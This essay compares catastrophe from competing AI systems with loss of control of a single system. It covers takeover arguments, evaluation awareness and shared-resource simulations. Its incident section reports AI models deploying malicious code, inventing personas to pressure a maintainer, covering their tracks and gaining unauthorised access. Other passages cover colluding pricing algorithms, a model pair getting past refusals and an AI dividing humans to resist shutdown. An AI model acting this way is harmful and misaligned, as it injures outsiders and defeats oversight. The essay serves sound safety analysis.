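# Interaction between competing AI systems as a source of catastrophe, compared with losing control of a single system

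## What do "loss of control" and "multi-agent risk" mean?

Loss of control and multi-agent risk are two dangers that researchers associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. Multi-agent risk is danger that comes from the interaction of several AI systems and would be absent or much smaller if each acted alone. Either could in principle end in catastrophe. The two overlap because people might lose control of a group of interacting systems, so any comparison depends on where one draws the line between them.

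### AI agents and whose wishes they follow

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one when somebody connects it to a mailbox and a bank card and tells it to arrange a holiday. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 44 researchers, reserves the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that it is not always clear which systems qualify.

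In late 2026, people use AI agents singly, in small teams and in large groups. *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes a one-person operation in which nine agents prepare meetings, draft quotes and write content, while only Gölles talks to customers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. According to *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), some software builders now organise their agents like a company, with specialists and with critics that write no code. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues could already cite groups of agents that traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle. As agents with different owners come to share markets and networks, their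 effects on one another begin to matter in practice.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what a named party wants. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define it relative to the values of "another entity", which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of party matters because an agent that bargains hard over a used car can be well aligned with the buyer and useless to the seller. It might also obey the buyer in ways that its developer, the company or state that trained the model, would forbid. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the actor on whose behalf it works. They note that some writers also require an aligned system to do good. Under the narrower definition, every agent could be aligned with its owner, and the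 owners could still want incompatible things.

### Losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected the definitions in use and found that they differ. Some writers connect loss of control with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost every mental task, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes only of a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it broadly enough to include a system operating beyond its designers' intended scope. Definitions also differ on whether people could regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in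 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not rule out people regaining control.

Stix and colleagues respond to the confusion by dividing loss of control into three degrees. They derived these by rating 12 scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. A runaway program that engineers shut down after an hour would be a deviation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

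Critch and Krueger treat control as a fallback for when people cannot understand a system or give it effective instructions. It includes shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. Most machines today have an owner who could do this. Their example of a machine that is hard to switch off by legitimate means is the internet, which has no such owner. Their extreme case is "prepotent" AI, technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of people could stop even if all of them agreed to try. An AI could be prepotent without being superintelligent, just as a virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

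None of this specifies how many systems are involved. A statement that experts signed at the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai refers to "one or more" systems outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by ASIS International, refers to at least one. Critch and Krueger go further and count any collection of automated decision-making units as an "AI system". Loss of control is therefore an outcome that could have many different causes. People usually have a narrower case in mind, in which one AI system, or copies of it, acts against its developer's intentions until nobody can stop it. This is single-system loss of control, the proper contrast to multi-agent risk.

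An AI takeover is a more specific event than loss of control, in which AI systems seize decisive power from people by force, deception or both. A takeover would involve loss of control, but people could also lose their influence without one, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their three degrees of loss of control because they considered it too uncertain, so their "strict loss of control" does not cover every way people could lose influence over the future.

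A world is unipolar if one AI-equipped actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The number of powers does not determine whether people are in control. If a government had obedient AI and no rivals, the world would be unipolar and some people would still control it. Ten AI systems could also divide the planet among themselves, which would make the world multipolar but leave no person in control.

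### Rival developers, rival systems and copies

Discussions of competition in AI often mix up three situations: developers racing each other, deployed AI systems interacting, and copies of one model working together.

In a race between developers, each developer gives up some safety for speed because it expects its rivals to do the same. The competitors are companies and states, and the harm can come from a single badly tested system. Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races among "hazardous social conditions", one causal step before the deployment of an AI system that humanity can neither stop nor survive. On this view, a race could lead someone to lose control of one system even if no two AI systems ever interacted.

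AI systems interact when agents that serve different owners meet in the same market, network or battlefield, whether or not anyone rushed to build them. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon offered a biology textbook for $24 million because each kept adjusting its price in response to the other. Hammond and colleagues describe the episode as amusing and harmless, but it illustrates multi-agent risk because neither program had escaped anyone's control and either would have been unremarkable alone.

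Copies of one model need not compete, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the kind of danger. Software is easy to duplicate, and a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances. Anthropic's proof team, for example, had one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running the same early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Each worked in its own sealed computing environment, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. If these copies jointly acted against their developer's intentions, that would be single-system loss of control, even with a thousand agents involved. The danger would be a multi-agent one if rival firms each used a copy to bargain with the others, because identical models would then be working for opposed interests.

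Some cases are mixed. Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A runs a powerful AI system lacking one key ability, and Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes unstoppable. Only one system escapes, but neither group is solely responsible for developing it, and the mistake is their failure to coordinate.

### Counting the people and the systems

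Critch and Krueger view the relation between people and AI as delegation, and they classify it by how many people delegate and how many AI systems do the work. The name of each category gives the number of people first. An institution counts as one person if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

In single/single delegation, one person relies on one system, as when a traveller asks an assistant to book a train. In single/multi delegation, one person relies on several systems, as in the case of Gölles and the nine agents. In multi/single delegation, several people share one system. The residents of a block of flats, for example, might have one program to run the heating and disagree about the temperature. Multi/multi delegation involves many people and many systems, as when buyers and sellers in an online market each send an agent to haggle.

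Most technical safety research up to 2020 concerned the single/single case. Critch and Krueger found this understandable, since getting one system to do what one person wants was still hard in many domains, but they thought an exclusive focus on it could mislead. Their reason is the "multiplicity thesis", which holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will be incentives for more people and more systems to become involved. Outsiders will want to share control of a system with so much potential impact. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, and will have commercial reasons to sell copies. Other research groups will have reasons to build their own version.

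The thesis concerns incentives and leaves open whether people would manage the result well. Critch and Krueger support the hopeful view with the Montreal Protocol, which states signed in 1987 to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They support the gloomy view with the First World War, in which military technology had advanced faster than military thinking. They make no prediction, but they recommend working out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers.

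### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. This gives three failure modes.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. In an experiment for the survey, two models were trained on opposite rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (move right in the United States, move left in India). They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Large teams also miscoordinate. Martin and colleagues recall that in Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

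Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. This covers any outcome in which some agent could be made better off without making another worse off. It includes war, but also a town in which every AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant so that its user can decide later. The restaurant case is a social dilemma, in which each party does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it.

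AI systems collude when they cooperate in ways that the people relying on them do not want. After many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. This strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense.

Better AI should reduce miscoordination, because more capable agents will communicate better and predict one another more accurately. But conflict and collusion arise from the agents' goals, and Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may make their outcomes worse.

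They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another does not, as the seller of a used car usually does. Network effects turn small local changes into large overall ones. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Selection pressures in training and in the market favour some traits over others, so agents rewarded for beating rivals may learn to deceive them. Destabilising dynamics are runaway effects such as the feedback loop behind the $24 million textbook.

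The fifth factor, commitment and trust, is awkward because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually also bind itself to a threat. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues call this possibility somewhat speculative and know of no dangerous example among advanced AI agents. The last factor, multi-agent security, concerns attacks that exploit the presence of many agents, and the evidence for it is firmer. In a 2024 experiment that the survey describes, Jones and colleagues combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. Individual models produced vulnerable code on request less than 3 percent of the time, while the pair did so 43 percent of the time.

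The survey covers only the risks that interaction between systems adds. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, including the alignment problem, so it does not show how large the added risks are compared with those it omits. According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the survey, most of the dynamics had not yet emerged in February 2025.

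### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In the passage, which Critch and Krueger quote, the machines converse with each other "to sharpen their wits", so even this early version of the worry involves more than one machine. Nick Bostrom discussed multipolar scenarios in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but technical work still dealt mostly with one system and one user. Critch and Krueger's 2020 delegation scheme gave researchers a vocabulary for cases with more systems or users. Critch went further than the joint report in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). Critch thought the likeliest source of existential risk was the side effects of many AI systems and their stakeholders competing where industry has no natural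 incentive to prevent the harm. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues found the earlier sketches of catastrophe illuminating and set out to provide more concrete examples "at a more modest scale".

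## How could people lose control of a single AI system?

The usual argument for single-system loss of control is a chain of five steps:

1. An AI system becomes very capable.
2. Its training has given it goals that its developer did not intend.
3. Like most goals, these are easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system has reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
4. It behaves well when it detects a test, so its developer does not notice the problem in time.
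5. It gains a position from which nobody can stop it.

Critics need to refute only one step to defeat the argument. Its proponents reply that the steps are not independent, because a more capable system would also be better at hiding and harder to stop.

The strongest version is in *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. A less absolute version comes from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as people do today, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

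### Becoming very capable

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can add processors to a computer, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. AI can also help to improve AI, so each advance could speed up the next. MIRI cites the board game Go as a precedent, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

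MIRI argues that a system capable of finishing long tasks in a surprising world must keep coming back to the task when its plans fail. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour, meaning only that the system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish already behaves like this within a game, finding another plan when an opponent blocks one. Companies want the same persistence in AI agents because customers will pay for agents that finish long jobs.

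The weak point in this account is how fast it assumes AI will improve. One commenter on *The Problem* disputes MIRI's claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all, and thinks the claim is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things. If AI in general follows the slower pattern, systems roughly as good as human experts will exist for some years before anyone builds a superintelligence, and people could use them to study and guard their successors. A defender of the essay concedes that the passage is exaggerated but doubts that a few extra years would save anyone. The objection doesn't refute the first step, but slower progress would make the later steps harder to complete unnoticed.

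### Goals that the developer did not choose

Developers build a modern AI system by running a training procedure that adjusts its internal settings until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals directly, and they understand little of what results inside. MIRI calls it a failure of outer alignment when the developer trains for the wrong thing, and a failure of inner alignment when the developer trains for the right thing but the system acquires some other goal that happened to produce good scores. MIRI's example of an inner failure is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it left people with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people invented junk food.

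Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton have a similar worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback. This technique, which Christiano helped invent, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that both consider it a temporary fix because it rewards high ratings rather than the help those ratings were supposed to measure. MIRI expects the technique to fail completely once AI systems propose plans that no human rater can judge.

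But the comparison with evolution shows only that training can miss its target, not by how much. Developers can inspect and retrain a system in ways that natural selection never could, and a slightly wrong goal might only make the system irritating. MIRI's answer is that a slightly wrong goal that is harmless in a weak system may be disastrous if a far stronger one pursues it to the limit.

Tests don't always find hostile goals, either. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The models included a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

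### Why most goals make power useful

MIRI gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. A person who wants to switch the system off or give it a new goal is also an obstacle, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. This is true even if the system has no survival instinct. Energy, materials and computing power would also help the system, as they would with almost any goal. People need many of the same resources to live, and they could also build a second superintelligence with different goals. MIRI concludes that most goals a superintelligence might have would put it in conflict with humanity.

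The conclusion is much stronger for open-ended goals than for limited ones. An agent whose only goal is to file a tax return by Friday would gain little from controlling a power station. MIRI's argument therefore depends on the claim that any system good at long tasks will pursue some goal equally relentlessly in every situation. But companies might build agents that work hard on a long task and then stop.

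One economic objection is that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one, so a superintelligence might have reason to keep people around. MIRI replies that trade lasts only while the stronger party gains more from it than from using force or replacing the weaker party, as people replaced horses with cars.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

The clearest real-world evidence about these steps came from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

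In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it through unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

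Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible within its limits, which may have pushed the agent towards extreme measures. But it also acted this way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. Fake identities and human help were useful for finishing the task, much as MIRI's argument predicts. No agent tried to break out of its sealed environment or attack AISI's own systems, so the argument's more alarming predictions did not come true.

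Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had understood what it was doing (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recreated the moment before the attack, using another program to simulate the internet so that no real person was at risk. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

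After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. The result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

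Mythos 5 often justified its actions by calling the maintainer a simulated character. For instance, it took signs that the maintainer used AI tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the assigned task.

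The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The figure was 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did so. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring, because the main reason for holding back in its written reasoning was some practical difficulty, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

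These experiments cover only security challenges, and they rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify. Even so, I doubt the results are just an artefact of one badly designed exercise. Training had left several models so strongly inclined to finish the task that they broke limits they could state correctly when asked. This is good evidence of unintended behaviour, but much weaker evidence of a lasting goal that a system would pursue after its task was over.

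### Good behaviour under test

MIRI thinks that tests before release cannot settle whether a superintelligence has such problems, just as watching a politician play a board game cannot settle whether they would abuse power. A system with the wrong goals and a good understanding of its situation would have reason to behave well until it could act freely. Training it to stop producing suspicious reasoning might only teach it to hide that reasoning.

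Current models often detect tests. Christiano says AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, so its bad record probably reflects how it acts when it does not suspect a test. The newer Claude models attacked far less but suspected a test far more, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better detection of tests.

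Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a wider trend in pre-release tests, with several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems weakening.

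A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic tried to measure how often its models do act on it by examining signals inside the model as well as its words. cheema reports that these signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a low rate of misconduct is hard to interpret.

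A system can recognize tests without hiding anything. A well-aligned system might notice a test, mention it and behave exactly as it would elsewhere, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its published guidance. A system that did mean to hide something would also have to tell tests from reality reliably. Mythos 5 got this wrong in July, when it described real people as part of a test and then behaved badly in public, where a human reviewer could catch it.

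MIRI also argues that the problem would remain even if current tests were perfect, because developers can safely study only systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. A commenter on *The Problem* compares this to raising a dragon in a city, where whatever the owners learn from the baby has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. Another commenter replies that every new situation differs from the last, but a difference matters only if it affects the thing one relies on, and a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Christiano, quoted in the discussion, accepts that developers have to succeed the first time it counts, but says they can learn a good deal from earlier failures.

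I find the reply convincing if the claim is only that untested conditions are fatal. It is less convincing if a system is already deceiving its testers, because the system has then distorted the evidence from earlier tests.

### A position from which nobody can stop it

Concealment would not help an AI if people could still shut it down. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing nearly two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer tests and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes that they could develop quickly. They could also prepare several routes to power at once and would need only one to work.

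Christiano puts more weight on human weakness. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he describes a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and thinks developers are quite likely to lose control of their systems at some point during it. They might not notice in time, because their methods of assessing risk are immature. Slowing down might also put them at a serious disadvantage, partly because somebody could steal the system or the techniques behind it while they waited.

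A system working against its developer or a government could then look for human allies. In the lecture that Gibbs reports, Christiano said that it could play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government ordered a drastic shutdown, the system could confuse ordinary people about whether AI was out of control, the government was abusing its powers or a technology company was to blame. Officials would have to persuade the public and the companies to accept an expensive emergency measure while the facts were in dispute. If these groups failed to act together, the system would not need to defeat all of them.

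The July incident included a very small example of this, when one agent invented people to put social pressure on a maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI could end the runs because it controlled the machines they ran on. An agent trying to avoid being shut down would need somewhere else to run, and probably money and willing human helpers. Disagreement between governments might protect humanity in some cases, since a system that fooled one government would still have to deal with the others.

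However, AISI warns that the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow and depended on alert individuals. As businesses and governments come to depend on AI, switching it off will also disrupt them more. This last step has the least direct evidence behind it. Nobody has observed an AI system in such a position, and the case for expecting one depends mainly on how capable future systems become and how long people take to respond.

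### Is "rogue" the right word?

Newspapers often say that an AI agent has "gone rogue". Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. "Rogue" suggests that an agent has rebelled to pursue its own plans, but AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to complete the task AISI had set.

Other incidents fit Moody's description even better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the evaluation was misconfigured and the connection was live. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and, as of September, had found no other case as serious. One could reasonably describe all this as bad engineering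 around a system that does assigned work with too little care.

The usual reply is that harm does not depend on motive. The malicious code would have been just as bad for the maintainer if it had come from an agent that was only trying to pass a test. MIRI's argument never required malice. Stockfish captures pieces to win the game, and a builder destroys grass to clear a site, without malice in either case.

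An agent's motive still helps predict what it will do next. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may stop when the task ends, and clearer limits may restrain it, as the instruction not to attack did in 22 of 25 samples. A system with a lasting goal of its own would have reason to look for ways around the limits. The 2026 incidents mostly involved the first kind, so they are weaker evidence of an approaching takeover than the word "rogue" implies. Relying on instructions is still risky, since three failures in 25 samples is a high rate for an explicit prohibition.

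### What the argument leaves out

MIRI pictures a chess game between humanity and one superintelligence. MIRI discusses other AI systems mainly as something the superintelligence would want to prevent, because people might build a second one to oppose it. Rival developers come up mainly to explain why caution at one company is not enough, since a careful project may halt while others carry on. Christiano puts more weight on rivalry, as a reason companies and governments may refuse to slow down, but the danger in the scenario still comes from AI systems working against human control.

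The two commenters who discussed the dragon also didn't consider what many dragons might do to one another, or to the city, if every one of them obeyed its owner. The commenter who proposed the dragon argued that a hundred dragons with a hundred owners would pose the same problem as one, since the owners would still have to apply lessons from young dragons to adults. The other agreed to talk about a single dragon because the number made no difference to that point.

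## How can AI systems that obey their owners still harm everyone together?

Suppose developers solved the problems described so far, and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The owners would still want incompatible things, and they would have stronger means of pursuing them. This can harm everyone in ways that predate AI. Economists have long studied how people ruin a resource they all need, and political scientists have studied how states stumble into wars that leave both sides worse off. Obedient AI systems would not obviously remove either problem, and they may also react to one another faster than anyone can follow.

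### Ten firms and a safety check

Imagine ten firms in one industry, each running its operations through AI agents. The agents perform a safety check before they act, and the check costs money. A firm that drops the check gains $3 million. But this makes accidents more likely, and because accidents hurt the whole industry, each of the ten firms loses $1 million, including the one that dropped the check.

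A firm thinking only of itself will drop the check, because it gains 3 and loses 1 by doing so, whatever the other nine do. Their choices affect the firm's total losses, but not the net 2 it gains from dropping its own check. So all ten drop the check, and each gains 3 once and loses 1 ten times, ending at minus 7. If they had all kept it, each would be at zero.

| Firms that drop the check | Result for each firm that drops it | Result for each firm that keeps it |
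|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

The first firm or two to drop the check benefit. Once every firm has dropped it, a firm that restored it alone would be worse off, because its payoff would fall from minus 7 to minus 9.

This is a social dilemma, and it can arise even when every AI system is obedient and competent. An AI agent advising a firm would be right to recommend dropping the check, and a more capable agent might recommend it sooner. The dilemma exists whenever one firm's gain is larger than its own share of the damage but smaller than the damage to the whole group. Here the gain is 3, the firm's share of the damage is 1, and the total damage is 10. A race between developers can have the same structure.

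The outcome depends heavily on whose wishes the agents follow. An agent aligned with humanity would refuse to drop the check, because dropping it destroys 10 to gain 3. An agent aligned with its firm cares about the other nine firms only as much as its firm does. Even modest concern could be enough. If each owner minded a rival's loss a quarter as much as its own, the nine rivals' losses would count as 2.25, more than the net private gain of 2, and every firm would keep the check.

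Selfish firms might also keep the check if they faced the same choice every month. A firm that dropped it would gain 2 that month, then lose 7 in every later month because its rivals would drop it too. But the rivals would have to notice that the firm had dropped the check, which is hard when the check is deep inside another company's software. A fine of more than 2 would also work, if somebody had the power to impose it.

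### The boats that kept fishing

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a case where the parties differ in their scruples. A hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, some because their captains can't bear to hurt the animals and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a full catch while the ninety have nothing to sell, and Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

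The parable adds the effect of competition to the arithmetic of the ten firms. Even if most owners want their agents to behave well, competition may reward the few who don't, and the others must then copy them or lose business. Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour nobody could predict from the alignment of each one. They expect such swarms because aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned collective, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. They still consider it essential to train safe agents, and expect an environment with more of them to be safer overall.

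They compare the result to the "state of nature" of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people live in constant strife because no common power keeps order. They argue that AI agents do not yet have the laws and reputations that give the scrupulous captain some protection among people.

That comparison is somewhat too bleak for the present, because the agents' owners mostly have a social fabric even if the agents may lack one. If a company's agent cheats a customer, the customer can sue the company if they notice and can work out whose agent did it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, doubts that this will remain easy once agents of different owners routinely negotiate prices and decide which job applications reach a shortlist, because no person will see most of these exchanges. Baronchelli expects several sovereigns instead of Hobbes's one. A few platforms would govern their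 own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes between platforms.

### Can language models share a lake?

Experiments can show whether today's models fall into such traps without human intervention. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates five agents, all running the same language model, that fish from a shared lake. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. Each agent decides privately how much to catch, and then the catches are made public and the agents discuss them. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

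Five agents that take 10 tons each leave 50 tons in the lake, which grow back to 100. They can do this for all 12 months of the simulation and finish with 120 tons each. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing after that.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models through this simulation, called GovSim, and through two mathematically equivalent versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. They repeated each version five times. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for the whole year in 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent. Several weaker models used up the resource in the first month of every run.

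The successful groups were also fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a habit of restraint before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to moderate its behaviour. Communication seems to have helped more generally, since letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 percent.

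These failures differ from the ten-firm trap. Even a perfectly selfish fisherman wants there to be fish next month, so a group that empties the lake in January has failed at foresight as much as at cooperation. Piatti and colleagues similarly attribute the failures to most models' inability to work out the long-term effect of their actions on the group. More capable models should therefore do better, as the larger ones already did in 2024.

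A short addition to the prompt also improved survival considerably. Piatti and colleagues based it on a theory of moral thinking in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which tells each agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the largest sustainable catch. The agents therefore receive the sustainable limit along with the moral consideration, and being given that limit may account for much of the improvement.

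Later studies have added leaders and unequal rights to these simulations. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) proposes that agents could manage a shared resource better if they elected leaders. In GovSim all the agents had equal rights, which is rarely the case among companies or states, so *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces one agent with a formal right to take everything that is left.

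The most telling successor to GovSim may be *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), in which five agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can penalise large catches, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the lake cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group, including laws that expelled members, but almost never passed them. This is closer to a real social dilemma than GovSim, because the group had written down the remedy and did not adopt it. However, reluctance to expel a colleague is not obviously a fault, and the researchers could shift it by steering the agents differently.

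None of these agents worked for rival owners. The original GovSim agents received neutral instructions, worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. A company that deployed a fishing agent would probably give it less neutral instructions.

### Why do two sides fight when both would lose less by settling?

The ten firms never negotiated, but hostile states usually do, and they sometimes go to war anyway. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon treated this as a puzzle, since war destroys things both sides value and there should therefore be a peaceful deal that each prefers to fighting.

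Suppose two sides contest something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. The fight could be a war, a price war, a lawsuit or an exchange of cyberattacks. At even odds, each side expects to win 50 on average, so fighting is worth 30 to it after subtracting the 20. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. Each side's share can fall anywhere between 30 and 70, and the width of that range, 40, equals the combined losses they avoid by not fighting.

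Now suppose that each side believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, perhaps because each has a weapon that the other doesn't know about. Fighting now looks worth 80 minus 20, or 60, to both sides. Each demands at least 60, and no split of 100 can give both that much, so they fight, even though they can't both be right about their chances.

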